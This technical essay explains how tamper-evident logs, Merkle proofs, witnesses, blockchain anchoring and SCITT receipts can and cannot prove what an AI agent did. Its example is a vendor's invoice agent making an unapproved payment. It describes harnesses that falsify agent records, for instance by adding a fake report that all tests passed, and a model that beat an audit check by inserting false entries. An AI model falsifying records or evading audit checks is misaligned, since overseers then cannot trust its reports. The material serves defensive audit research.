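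Lᵢ = H(0x00 ‖ mᵢ)

N = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

The sign ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 keep leaves and nodes apart, so that nobody can pass off a node as a record. With the month's first eight records the tree looks like this:

```
                  R8
              /        \
         N1234          N5678
        /     \        /     \
      N12     N34    N56     N78
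     /  \    /  \   /  \    /  \
    L1  L2  L3  L4 L5  L6  L7  L8
```

The fingerprint at the top, R8, is the *root*, and it takes the place of the chain's head. The *inclusion proof* for record 7 consists of three fingerprints: L8, N56 and N1234. The arbitrator, who has the text of record 7 and a root from an outside party, calculates:

1. L7 = H(0x00 ‖ m₇)
2. N78 = H(0x01 ‖ L7 ‖ L8)
3. N5678 = H(0x01 ‖ N56 ‖ N78)
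4. R8 = H(0x01 ‖ N1234 ‖ N5678)

If the result equals the root, record 7 was in the log with exactly this text. The arbitrator has seen only three strings that commit to the other records, not the records themselves.

Doubling the number of records adds one level to the tree and one fingerprint to the proof. A proof for a log of a million records needs about 20 fingerprints (2²⁰ is a little over a million), or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) measured proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 fingerprints, for a log of 10,000 entries. Zhang built PunkGo, a program that logs an agent's actions on the user's own computer, with a median processing time of under 1.3 milliseconds per action. Zhang also notes that someone with full control of the computer can rebuild the whole tree, just as with a chain.

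The log grows, so its root changes with every record. A *consistency proof* shows that a newer root covers everything the older one did, in the same order. On the evening of the payment the tree had seven records, and its root was

R7 = H(0x01 ‖ N1234 ‖ H(0x01 ‖ N56 ‖ L7))

The next day an eighth record arrives and the root becomes R8. The proof that connects the two roots consists of L7, L8, N56 and N1234. A checker who holds both roots uses L7, N56 and N1234 to recalculate R7, and then all four to recalculate R8. If the vendor has rewritten record 7 in the meantime, it has no version of L7 that produces both roots, because the original produces only R7 and the altered one only R8. For a log of n records, Laurie and colleagues show that the proof needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 fingerprints, which is 21 for a million records.

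### Witnesses

A *transparency log* is an append-only log whose operator must provide both kinds of proof on request. But an operator can keep two trees, show one to the firm and the other to the arbitrator, and give correct proofs for each. Laurie and colleagues concede that this practice, called *equivocation*, defeats their checks, so that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

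Witnesses close most of this gap. A *witness* stores the last checkpoint it accepted from a log. When the operator sends a newer one, the witness checks the consistency proof and adds its own signature, called a *cosignature*, only if the new state extends the old one. transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* describes this as a defense against "split view attacks", another name for equivocation. A witness that has cosigned the seven-record checkpoint with the payment to a new account will refuse to cosign an eight-record checkpoint in which the money went to a known supplier, whereas a timestamp authority would sign both.

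A witness can vouch only for what the operator showed it. As a developer pointed out on the Sigsum mailing list (2022), where the builders of one such log discuss it, a cosignature doesn't rule out split views, and several independent witnesses are needed to convince a user. The specification *tlog cosignature* accordingly has readers check for a quorum of cosignatures before they rely on an inclusion proof. If there are n witnesses and a reader demands q cosignatures, two conflicting checkpoints can both reach the quorum only if at least

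2q − n

witnesses sign both. With five witnesses and a quorum of three, one dishonest witness is enough. With a quorum of four it takes three, but then the log stalls whenever two witnesses are offline.

Public logs work for certificates because certificates are already public, but an invoice vendor can't publish its customers' payments. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a draft standard from August, therefore keeps the log on the operator's own server and sends out only signed checkpoints. The operator has to declare the longest interval it will allow between checkpoints, so that a missing one is a warning. A witness has to compare each checkpoint with the last one it accepted, and must treat a mismatch as evidence of tampering, not as an error to retry. The draft doesn't count a witness that the operator runs.

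With such checkpoints, the vendor can also prove that it has left out nothing that was in the committed log between, say, records 3 and 9. This does not prove that the vendor logged every payment in the first place.

### Whom the reader has to trust

Each kind of outside party replaces trust in the vendor with trust in someone else, and the choice depends mostly on who must be convinced that the records are unaltered. A public blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement, so no single computer can rewrite an old entry. A custodian is a company that stores the records themselves under contract.

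| Outside party | What the reader has to trust | What the outside party sees | What it could do if it cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp authority | Its clock and the secrecy of its key | One fingerprint at a time | Backdate a token for an altered log |
| Witnessed transparency log | That too few witnesses collude to reach a second quorum | Checkpoints; a public log also holds the entries | Help the operator show different logs to different readers |
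| Public blockchain | That the network keeps running and old entries stay final | A root, the sender's account and the time, which everyone can see | No single party can rewrite an entry |
| Custodian under contract | Its honesty and its independence from the operator | Every signed record it stores | Together with the operator, invent, drop or change records |

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that the blockchain is the only option that doesn't require the parties to agree in advance on whom to trust, and that this justifies its higher cost when two organizations have no common intermediary. They think a timestamp authority or a transparency log may be the better choice when the organizations already agree on an auditor.

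I would put it less strongly than that, so to speak, because some agreement is still necessary:

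## What can notarization not guarantee?

Suppose the firm and the vendor settle on an outside party, and the vendor deposits the head of its log there every evening. Call the log up to record 7 *x*, its fingerprint H(x), and the time that the outside party attached to the fingerprint *T*. Someone who holds both *x* and the anchor, and who trusts the outside party's clock, then knows this much:

*x* existed in exactly this form by time *T*.

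If the vendor later presents an altered version of a record, anyone with that version and the anchor can detect the change. Brömme (2026) describes the same guarantee in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* and points out that it doesn't establish who wrote a record, whether anyone authorized the action, or whether the content is true.

Notarization establishes the latest date a record could have been written, but not the earliest. A record dated Monday that first appears under Friday's anchor may have been written on Thursday night. The vendor can establish an earliest date by copying the previous evening's token into the next record, since nobody could have known the token's signature before the authority issued it.

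Integrity in this sense doesn't imply completeness. A log can be perfectly intact and lack a payment.

### Changes before the next anchor

Until the evening deposit, the vendor can rewrite record 7 as freely as if there were no outside party. How much of the log is open in this way depends on how fast it grows:

open records = records per minute × (minutes between anchors + minutes until the anchor is final)

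The formula should include the delay because, as Brömme argues, the relevant time is when the outside system irrevocably includes the fingerprint, not when the vendor sends it.

The formula matters little for an agent that pays ten invoices a month. But suppose the vendor keeps one log for all its customers and adds six records a minute. If we ignore the delay, hourly anchoring leaves up to 360 records open, and anchoring every minute leaves up to six. Bindschaedler and colleagues projected that one anchor would cost about $6.89 on the main Ethereum blockchain and 0.23 cents on a rollup, a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. The table applies those prices to the vendor's log.

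| Time between anchors | Records open | Anchors per day | Daily cost on Ethereum | Daily cost on a rollup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 8,640 | 1 | $7 | Less than a cent |
| One hour | 360 | 24 | $165 | 6 cents |
| One minute | 6 | 1,440 | $9,914 | $3.30 |
| Ten seconds | 1 | 8,640 | $59,486 | $19.83 |

The prices assume a particular exchange rate and network load, but those in the rollup column are low enough that cost is a poor reason to anchor only once a day. An outage is a better reason for delay. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the agent keeps working while the blockchain is unreachable, so the unanchored period grows, and that an operator may also delay on purpose.

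A deadline for registering records can limit alteration, depending on whose clock it uses. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is an IETF architecture in which companies sign statements and register them with an outside service, which issues receipts. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) compare registration to notarization in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, adapts the architecture to agents and has the service reject any record submitted more than 300 seconds after the operator's software captured it. At six records a minute, that should leave about 30 open to alteration. But the operator's software writes the capture time, and the profile sets no limit on the gap between an action and its capture. The operator could hold a record for a day, alter it and mark it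 as just captured.

Adding a second notary does not protect records that have not yet been anchored, because neither notary has received them. Anchoring important records individually and immediately, as Brömme recommends for approvals and external tool calls, helps more. Routine records can be anchored in periodic batches.

### Payments that never reach the log

If the vendor's software sends the 48,000 euros without writing a record, the log holds nine records, numbered 1 to 9, and every anchor still verifies. Anchoring more often or adding witnesses doesn't help, because a consistency proof compares the log only with earlier versions of itself.

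Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as an explicit non-goal. Their design links each batch of records to the previous one, so it can detect a missing batch, but it can't detect a record that the vendor drops before sealing the batch.

The IETF standard for SCITT acknowledges that companies can register some of their statements and withhold others, and it advises readers to reject any statement without a receipt from a service they trust. In the invoice example, the bank would refuse a payment order unless a receipt showed that the order was already in the log, so a payment missing from the log would not go out. This would be a good remedy, but it needs the bank's cooperation and fails if the vendor can log in to the bank another way.

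Without such a rule, somebody has to compare the log with an account that the vendor didn't write. *Disclosure Evidence* (Dogru, 2026) describes how to do this for agents that read a database through a gateway. The database counts the queries it receives, and a checker compares the change in those counts over a period with the gateway's receipts. Each item gets one of five results: it matched, it happened without a receipt, it has a receipt but no sign that it happened, a stated rule excluded it, or the evidence is inconclusive. If any counter has gone down, the whole period fails, so that an attacker who resets the counters doesn't get a clean report.

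The gateway's clock can run a few seconds behind the database's, which moves a genuine receipt outside the period and makes an ordinary query look like a bypass. Dogru's procedure treats such cases as undecided. The procedure also can't show that every query had its own receipt, since one receipt for a table accounts for any number of queries to that table in the same period.

For invoices, the firm's bank statement can take the place of the database's counts.

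### Records that were false from the start

Notarization cannot guarantee that a record was true when it was anchored. The vendor might write the false approval immediately, date it 10:42 and anchor it that evening, and the record would pass every check, even ten years later. According to the IETF standard, registering a statement proves only that its issuer produced it. Brömme gives the example of a compromised logging system that suppresses the real message and anchors a harmless substitute.

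Notarization cannot guarantee that a record was correct when it was notarized, even if nobody lied. If Fujitsu had anchored Horizon's branch accounts every evening, a subpostmaster could have shown that somebody changed a figure the following week. But if a bug had produced a false shortfall during the day, that evening's anchor would have included it.

The finance manager's own signature on the payment protects against a false record, which adding notaries doesn't, because the vendor can't produce that signature. The anchor still has some value because it commits the vendor to its original account. If that account puts the approval at 10:42 and the manager can show that they were on a flight without internet access then, the vendor can no longer move the approval to the afternoon. SCITT lets a company register a later statement that replaces an earlier one, but both stay in the log. If the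 vendor "corrected" the record of a March payment in April, the arbitrator could see that the correction came after the firm complained.

### Two histories, one of them convenient

The vendor could also equivocate by anchoring two versions of its log on the same evening and later showing whichever one suits it. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, warns that signed, chained receipts can't reveal this without an outside witness or a transparency service.

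Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by splitting a log of 10,000 records at ten different points. The hash chain and the Merkle tree detected none of the splits. With anchors, the verifier detected all ten, because the second version didn't match the roots already deposited for the original. This only works if the verifier knows which deposits to check, so the operator has to announce in advance which blockchain account it uses. If two deposits from that account claim the same position, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misbehavior. An operator that never named its account could present whichever deposit suits it.

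Emirdag's profile leaves a similar opening. It guarantees that no two readers will see different versions of a chain, but each agent identifier has its own chain and the operator assigns the identifiers. The vendor could register the same agent under two identifiers and keep two valid chains. Writing the log's name, the account and the agent's identifier into the contract before the first payment would probably be a sufficient remedy. Witnesses help once the log has a fixed name, but anchoring more often doesn't, because the vendor can anchor both chains every minute.

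### A fingerprint without its data

Notarization cannot guarantee that records stay readable. Suppose a vendor reports that it has lost the text of records 6 to 10. An outside party still has the log's head from each evening, but the text can't be read from the heads. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that in this situation the anchor proves a log existed while its content is unrecoverable. They encrypt each record's content under its own key, so the vendor could also make the records unreadable without deleting them, by refusing to hand over the keys.

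An arbitrator can sometimes recover the original wording by testing guesses. Suppose the arbitrator has h₆ and knows every character of record 7 except whether it read "new account" or "known supplier". The arbitrator can compute the fingerprint for both wordings and see which one gives the anchored e09b. This works only when there are few possibilities and everything else is known exactly. Toraman treats such guessing as a privacy problem, because outsiders could work out an amount from its fingerprint, and suggests using a MAC with a secret key for such values. The arbitrator then couldn't test guesses without the vendor's key.

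The firm is better protected if it receives a copy of each record along with the token, or if a custodian stores the records themselves. Anchoring the same fingerprint again adds no protection. A contract clause that makes a lost record a breach won't recover the text, but it settles who pays for the loss.

### A notary that helps the vendor

Emirdag requires the notary, which holds the agent's records, to be independent of the operator, and states that the tamper-evidence guarantees are void if one entity fills both roles. Separate companies can still collude, and readers who rely only on the notary's receipts won't notice. Emirdag calls this the fundamental limitation of any two-party evidence system.

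The profile also bars the notary from having a financial interest in the agent's behavior, but the vendor would presumably choose and pay the notary, as companies do with their auditors. This creates a conflict of interest, though a weaker one than if the vendor kept its own log.

Emirdag points out that a dishonest notary can't forge the operator's signature on its own, and can't rewrite old fingerprints without contradicting receipts that others already hold. The firm should therefore keep its receipts outside both companies' systems. It could also ask the vendor to register each record with two services, which SCITT allows, so that both services would have to cheat.

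The IETF standard has one rule that a dishonest pair could abuse. A service whose signing key has leaked may roll its log back to a point before the leak and continue with a new key. This is sensible after a real theft, but the pair could also falsely claim a leak to explain why a week's records had disappeared. Only someone with receipts from that week would have evidence to challenge them.

### When nobody checks

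Even when all the tokens are in order, a rewritten log can go undetected if no one checks them. Bindschaedler and colleagues rely on an outside watcher to notice when deposits become irregular. To give people a reason to check, they suggest that operators could in future put up money that anyone can claim by proving tampering.

Brömme proposes that software regularly recompute the fingerprints, look for gaps in the sequence and anchor its own reports. This takes little computing, and the firm should run it, since a monitoring service run by the vendor has the same problem as the log. Software can compare fingerprints, but a person needs much longer to decide whether the recorded actions were acceptable. Help Net Security reported that the agent behind the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face took roughly 17,600 actions over five days, and calculated that a person reading one action a minute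 would need twelve days without sleep.

### Why no seal can show that every payment complied

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves the general form of the missing payment case. The proof is short, and most of its content is in the model.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, from independent writers, such as a mail gateway that another team runs. They assume that the audited party, which writes and may sign its own records, can leave out an action but never records one that didn't happen. They also assume that independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party can't alter or forge those records. A *world* is one complete history of a period, including its records, that fits these assumptions.

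An auditor applies a rule to the records and returns one of three verdicts on a claim such as "every payment in March complied with the policy":

- *Contradicted* means that the records establish at least one violation.
- *Supported* means that the records show every action was captured and every one complied.
- *Undecidable* covers everything else.

A rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Write R(w) for the records that the rule reads in world w. The lemma is then:

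If R(w₁) = R(w₂), and the claim is true in w₁ but false in w₂, a sound rule returns "undecidable" in both.

The rule receives the same input in w₁ and w₂, so it must return the same answer in both. "Supported" would be wrong in w₂, and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁.

For the invoice log, let w₁ be a month in which the agent made nine payments, all within the grant. Let w₂ be the same month with a tenth payment of 48,000 euros that nobody approved and the vendor didn't record. The nine rows, the fingerprints, the vendor's signatures, the head and the evening tokens are identical in w₁ and w₂, so an auditor who reads only these can't tell the two months apart.

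Three corollaries follow. If a violating action could always be added without changing the independent records, no sound rule ever returns "supported". The same holds if the policy requires a person to approve the details of each action and the independent records don't show such an approval, because there is a twin world in which nobody gave it. The corollary that matters most for notarization says that signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the entries that the audited party submits can't justify "supported" either. The omitted payment changes none of them. (Zhao and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a hash chain flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications.)

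The model leaves out fabrication, although the vendor in the example is prepared to invent an approval. Allowing fabrication would not let the vendor's log support stronger conclusions, because it adds possible worlds, and a rule that has to be right in more worlds can't do better than before. The result depends on the assumption that an action can go unrecorded and that no independent record would reveal it. If every payment had to pass through a gateway outside the vendor's control, that assumption would fail and "supported" might be attainable.

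An accountant might fairly object that audits never deliver certainty. The lemma concerns what the records rule out, and it doesn't make a hidden payment likely. Zhao and colleagues don't cover sampling or which errors are too small to matter, and they don't offer their verdicts as professional audit opinions. An auditor may reasonably believe a vendor with a good history, but that belief is then based on the history, not the hash chain.

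A claim is easier to contradict than to confirm, because one authenticated violation is enough to contradict it, however many other records are missing. Zhao and colleagues prove this for policies that require a grant for each action. If the records show an action and a complete log of grants contains none that covers it, the claim is false no matter what else happened. The result assumes that nobody invents actions, at least where the audited party's own entry is the only evidence of the action. It also requires the log of grants to be complete and outside the audited party's control, since a row missing from an incomplete log may just have been lost.

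### Five states of an email audit

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the verdicts with an invented example, modeled on a law firm, in which an agent summarizes documents and emails them. The firm claims that a person approves every external email. Zhao and colleagues make this claim checkable by narrowing it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. Each of these emails must fall within a grant that specifies the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, and that a signed-in person approved beforehand. The agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway each keep a log.

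| Available evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's configuration, which allows email to any address and includes an approval step | Undecidable, because a configuration doesn't record any emails |
| One email on which all three logs agree, approved four seconds before delivery | This email complied; the claim about March depends on the rest |
| An email to a press address, with a confirmation in the agent's chat window and no grant in the server's complete log | Contradicted for the whole of March |
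| An email whose entry names no grant, from an hour for which the server's log is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| A signed and chained agent log that lists three emails, and a mail gateway that lists four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

In the press email, the user may well have meant to send it. The verdict establishes only that the required grant didn't exist.

An outside checkpoint would do little to explain the fourth email in the last row. The agent's log may have lost an entry, the agent may have sent the email by a route that nothing logs, or a person may have used the same account. The checkpoint could rule out that somebody removed the entry after it was made. It couldn't distinguish between the other explanations, but a gateway that recorded which program sent the email could.

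### Does numbering reveal a suppressed record?

Emirdag's profile gives every record a sequence number, and the notary refuses a record whose number doesn't follow the previous one. The profile presents a gap in the numbers or an odd timestamp as evidence of suppression, even if an attacker controls the software that captures the agent's actions.

A gap in the numbering can reveal a record that received a number and then went missing. If the vendor's software has signed and submitted record 8 but can't produce record 7, something is wrong. But the profile offers two ways to assign numbers. If the operator's software assigns them before submission, a payment it never captures gets no number, and the next payment becomes record 7. If the notary assigns them as records arrive, a record that never arrives leaves no gap. An attacker who controls the capture software can therefore suppress a payment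 without disturbing the count. Under the profile, the operator's signing key sits in separate hardware, but that hardware only signs the records it receives and can't detect missing ones.

The odd timestamp isn't much better as evidence. It might work for an agent that acts every ten seconds, but an invoice agent is idle most of the day.

Other SCITT drafts are more careful. Toraman forbids users of that profile to imply that no action occurred outside the part of the system that keeps records. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, covers AI systems that refuse requests, and requires one outcome for every recorded attempt:

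attempts = refusals + completions + errors

If a log contains ten attempts, two refusals and eight completions, deleting one completed attempt and its outcome leaves nine attempts, two refusals and seven completions, so the totals still balance. Kamimura points this out, and in the October 2026 version of the draft withdrew an earlier statement that logging the attempt first "prevents" selective logging. The draft now states only that an attempt without an outcome becomes visible if the attempt was registered.

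A number would be better evidence if the bank issued it. The vendor can't close a gap in a series that it doesn't control.

### Why early commitment is still worth having

Notarization still makes it harder to alter records after a dispute arises. Birkholz and colleagues want to stop the makers of statements from hiding or shredding evidence "when it becomes inconvenient later", and anchoring helps with this. On the evening of the payment, record 7 looks like any other payment. The firm may not complain until it reconciles its accounts at the end of the month, weeks after the vendor deposited the head of its log. To have a convenient record ready, the vendor would have had to falsify it before knowing which record would matter.

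A vendor could hedge by preparing alternative logs. But each head commits to the whole log, so to keep a choice between a true and a false version of each of ten records, the vendor would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 logs. A single log that favors the vendor throughout is easier to make, but it contains false statements about payments that nobody disputes, and the firm's own papers may contradict them.

The right interval therefore depends on how soon the operator learns that something has gone wrong. For a dispute that surfaces after a month, a daily anchor is almost as good as one every minute. But if an agent deletes a customer's database, the operator may know within minutes. With hourly anchors, a record waits half an hour on average before its fingerprint leaves the operator's systems, which is enough time for an engineer to edit it.

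The system can close this window by committing its record before it acts. *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) has the system record its decision to allow, refuse or question an action before the request goes out. The vendor's gateway could register "pay 48,000 euros to this account, no approval on file" and wait for the receipt before contacting the bank. The vendor could then still withhold the outcome, but it couldn't erase the record of the attempt. The delay would be a nuisance for an agent that reads thousands of files but hardly noticeable for one that pays invoices. Zhao and colleagues, whose proof sets the limit, also advise the firm in their example to anchor its agent's log with another party.

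Early commitment is weakest against a vendor that plans ahead. The gateway can detect at the moment of payment whether an approval exists, so a dishonest vendor could program it to forge one whenever none exists. The vendor wouldn't need to predict which payments will be disputed, and anchoring records every second wouldn't hinder the scheme. But the vendor would have to install the code before the first bad payment, and any engineer with access to the gateway's source could find it.

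## What does a second, independently written record add?

The bank's statement for the month lists ten payments. The vendor's log lists nine, because the vendor has deleted record 7. The vendor can recompute every fingerprint in its log, but it can't remove the payment from the bank's records, so an auditor who compares the two can find the missing payment.

The bank is a *second writer* here, meaning a party outside the audited party's control that keeps its own record of the same actions.

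### Matching in both directions

Accountants call this comparison reconciliation. The auditor picks the fields that both records contain, such as the account number, the amount and the date, and looks for entries without a partner. Let V be the payments in the vendor's log and B those in the bank's record:

B \ V = payments that only the bank recorded (a sign of omission)

V \ B = payments that only the vendor recorded (a sign of fabrication)

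If the vendor changed an entry, both lists contain something, since the bank still has the original version.

| What the vendor did to its log | Only in the bank's record | Only in the vendor's log |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted record 7 | 48,000 euros to the new account | Nothing |
| Added a payment that nobody sent | Nothing | The invented payment |
| Changed the amount in record 7 to 4,800 euros | 48,000 euros to the new account | 4,800 euros to the new account |
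| Changed "new account" to "known supplier" | Nothing | Nothing |
| Added a false approval | Nothing | Nothing |

The alterations in the last two rows would help the vendor most. Comparing one month's entries wouldn't reveal them, because banks don't label payees as new or known. But the grant covers only suppliers the firm has paid before, and the bank has the earlier statements. If the payee's account number never appears in them, the description "known supplier" is false.

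The false approval is harder to expose because the bank never sees approvals. An event's absence from the second record is evidence that it didn't happen only if the second writer would have recorded it, so exposing a false approval requires a second writer who sees approvals.

Records also sometimes fail to match when nobody has altered them. A payment that the gateway sends on 31 March may appear on the bank statement on 1 April, and a payment that the bank rejects may appear only in the gateway's log. The two sides should agree on rules for such cases before a dispute, or each will explain away any mismatch that hurts its case. A reference number that appears in both records removes most of the guesswork in matching entries.

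The match also doesn't show who sent the payment. If the agent uses the same bank login as the firm's staff, the vendor can still blame an employee. The firm can prevent this by giving the agent its own login that no employee holds. The arbitrator should get the statement directly from the bank, since the firm could edit a copy.

### Agent records with a single writer

Much of what agents do never goes through a bank. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents, where the harness usually keeps the only record of a run. They examined what an auditor can learn from that record alone and how much a second record helps.

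The audit began with the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and looked for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None of the 16 kept one, though three had an append-only log that the same software writes. A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company also found no such record and agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts. Human annotators rechecked some other parts of the audit but not these verdicts, so the finding rests on the two models. It also covers only frameworks with public code, which excludes Claude Code.

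Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to the record of aider, a coding harness, and modified aider to falsify that record. It left out the model's first reply in 14 runs, and in another 14 it added a paragraph the model never wrote, reporting that every test had passed. The chain verified on all 28 runs, which is the result Zhao and colleagues cite.

They also found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. In the runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the saved records were missing 37 of the 412 calls that the model sent, and 19 of the 28 runs were affected. Of the missing calls, 21 were in replies with multiple calls, 14 contained a setting that SWE-agent rejects, and two were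 unexplained. This fault is milder than an unrecorded payment because SWE-agent discarded the rejected calls. But an auditor who wanted to know what the model had tried to do would get a wrong answer from a record that looks complete.

Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with an outside account and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from one harness, SWE-agent.

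### Can a careful reader spot the change?

To test readers, Dai and colleagues took 115 records and made a copy of each with one alteration. They removed a step, added one that never happened, or altered a detail, such as changing a failed test to a passed one. They refined the alterations until a strong model that saw both versions side by side could not reliably pick the altered one, though a second model later did slightly better than chance. Readers then saw one version at a time.

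| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Unaltered records it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human annotators, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations but also suspected 42% of honest records, which is too many for a practical auditor. A fairer measure is the share of alterations caught minus the share of honest records suspected, which is 44 points for Claude, 43 for Gemini, 29 for DeepSeek and 27 for the annotators.

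Omissions were the hardest to notice. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude answered no for 7 of the 14 aider records with a missing reply, and for 5 of 13 honest records. DeepSeek answered no for 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones, so it rejected honest records more often than altered ones.

The records still helped the three models identify the software fault. They named it correctly in 74% to 91% of runs with the record, compared with at most 17% with only the final code. They were much worse at judging their own evidence. Each model had to quote the passages that supported its answer and report whether any of that support came from beyond the agent's own words. The models reported such support 18 to 55 percentage points more often than a mechanical check of who had written each passage found it.

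Better models will probably catch more clumsy edits. But if a harness omits a step without leaving a trace, no reader can detect the omission from the harness's record alone, just as a seal cannot reveal that a payment was left out of the sealed record.

### A ledger outside the harness

A harness can write anything in its own record, but it still has to contact the model and act on a computer, and Dai and colleagues recorded both. A proxy between the harness and the model logged every request and reply. A second recorder logged every program that started, its exit code (which shows success or failure) and every file that changed. These entries went into a hash-chained ledger that the harness could not edit, and a public timestamp service signed the ledger's latest fingerprint.

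A script then split each harness record into units, such as one piece of model text or one tool output, and compared them with the ledger in both directions. Each record format needed a splitting rule of 15 to 26 lines, and most needed exemptions for text that a harness legitimately adds.

| Test | Alterations reported | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The 28 runs in which aider lied | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
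| Runs with a second company's model, in five record formats | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Runs with a third company's model, with the rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses, added later under the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The test with 84 unaltered records is the most convincing, because Dai and colleagues committed every rule and exemption before the records existed. The script reported missing content in 15 of them, but SWE-agent really had omitted that content. In the test with 115 unaltered records, they wrote some exemptions after seeing the records, and without those the script would have flagged 37. In the last test, they had to correct their scoring afterwards to count five of the 52.

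A check that never raised an alarm would also have zero false alarms, so Dai and colleagues tested the script by comparing 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different run. The script flagged all 199.

In another test, a model was asked to beat the check. It had the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and it added one false entry to each of 100 records over two rounds. The check caught all 65 entries with new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record, because it tested only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger. A stricter version, in which each ledger entry can match only one entry in the record, caught all 50 attempts in the second round but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness. Similarly, if a log shows two payments of 900 euros to one supplier and the statement shows one, a careless script matches both to the same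 line.

### What the ledger misses, and who keeps it

The comparison doesn't cover the prompts that the harness writes, so it misses false entries there. It also can't fully check the last tool output of a run. That output never goes back to the model, so the proxy doesn't record it, and the other recorder records only whether the program succeeded. One of the two misses in the test of 66 was a final output in which somebody had changed "failed" to "passed".

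A harness can also give the model the same false result that it writes in its record. Dai and colleagues built one that changed a failed test to a passed one before either the model or the record received the result, so the proxy's entries were false too. The recorded return codes exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide and raised no alarm in 14 honest runs. A second record helps only if it doesn't receive the same false result, which is a good reason to record what happened on the machine as well as what the harness and the model exchanged.

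Dai and colleagues treat the harness as the adversary and assume that the party running the sandbox and keeping the ledger is honest. In the invoice example, the vendor runs both the harness and the sandbox, so the same ledger on its machines would protect the vendor against faulty software but do little for the firm. As the owner of the ledger's database, the vendor could switch off the lock that prevents edits.

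Dai and colleagues therefore looked for a copy that the operator doesn't hold. They retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned only 192 of 268 calls and 234 of 316, but those also matched.

The provider's copy would help in the dispute over record 7, because it should contain the forged invoice and the model's request to pay it. But it couldn't show whether the finance manager clicked "approve" unless the vendor's software passed that on to the model. The firm would probably also need the vendor's help to get the copy, since the vendor is the provider's customer.

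A second record adds modest overhead. The proxy added about a millisecond per call. The ledger needed 1.08 times the storage of the records it checked, or 2.78 times in the form the researchers used, because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step. These measurements come from five coding harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes. An agent that runs for weeks would produce far more data and probably more mismatches not caused by tampering.

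### Receipts from the service that was called

The service that receives an agent's call can write the second record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a protocol in which that service signs a receipt for the call. The receipt goes to the owner through a public log, so the operator doesn't have to pass it on.

Sello uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with the owner's public key but only the owner's private key can decrypt it. The agent carries an authorization token, and the issuer of the token has signed the owner's public key into it. If the firm's bank took part, it would do the following for each call:

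1. It checks the signature on the token and takes the firm's public key from it.
2. It makes the payment or refuses it.
3. It writes a receipt with an identifier for the agent, the type of action, fingerprints of the request and the answer, the outcome and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the firm's public key.
5. It signs the encrypted receipt with its own private key.
6. It submits the result to a transparency log, which returns a proof of inclusion.

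In short:

receipt = Sign(sk_bank, Encrypt(pk_firm, body))

The signed part also contains a fingerprint of the token in readable form, and the firm uses it to find its receipts:

1. It computes the fingerprint of the token and asks each log for the receipts that carry it.
2. It checks that each receipt names the log that returned it, and that the inclusion proof fits a state of the log that witnesses have countersigned.
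3. It looks up the bank's public key in a registry and checks the signature.
4. It decrypts the receipt and reads it.

Figuera assumes an adversary that controls the agent, the operator's servers and the network between them, but lacks the services' signing keys and the owner's private key. Figuera also assumes that at least one of the services the agent calls is honest. But a service can only confirm actions it took part in, so the owner needs an honest service for each kind of action. An honest mail provider, for example, can't confirm a bank transfer.

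The firm or the bank should issue the tokens. If the vendor issued them, it could put its own public key in place of the firm's. It could also make the payment under another token, and the firm wouldn't know which fingerprint to search for.

Someone who steals a service's key can forge its receipts until the service revokes the key. The log provides the outside clock used to determine which receipts came before the revocation, as with timestamped signatures.

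On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one about 0.28. An owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. Figuera measured these times with a mock log inside the same program, so they exclude the time needed to reach a real log over the network. A bank could answer the agent first and submit the receipt afterwards, which avoids delaying the payment but leaves a short period in which no receipt exists.

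Figuera is open about the gaps:

- If the agent calls no participating service, there is no receipt, and an empty log looks the same whether the agent was idle or acted elsewhere. Figuera suggests that certain services send regular signals whether or not the agent calls them, so that silence becomes suspicious, but has not built this.
- A service that colludes with the operator can sign a false receipt. Other services can contradict it only if a genuine action would have involved them.
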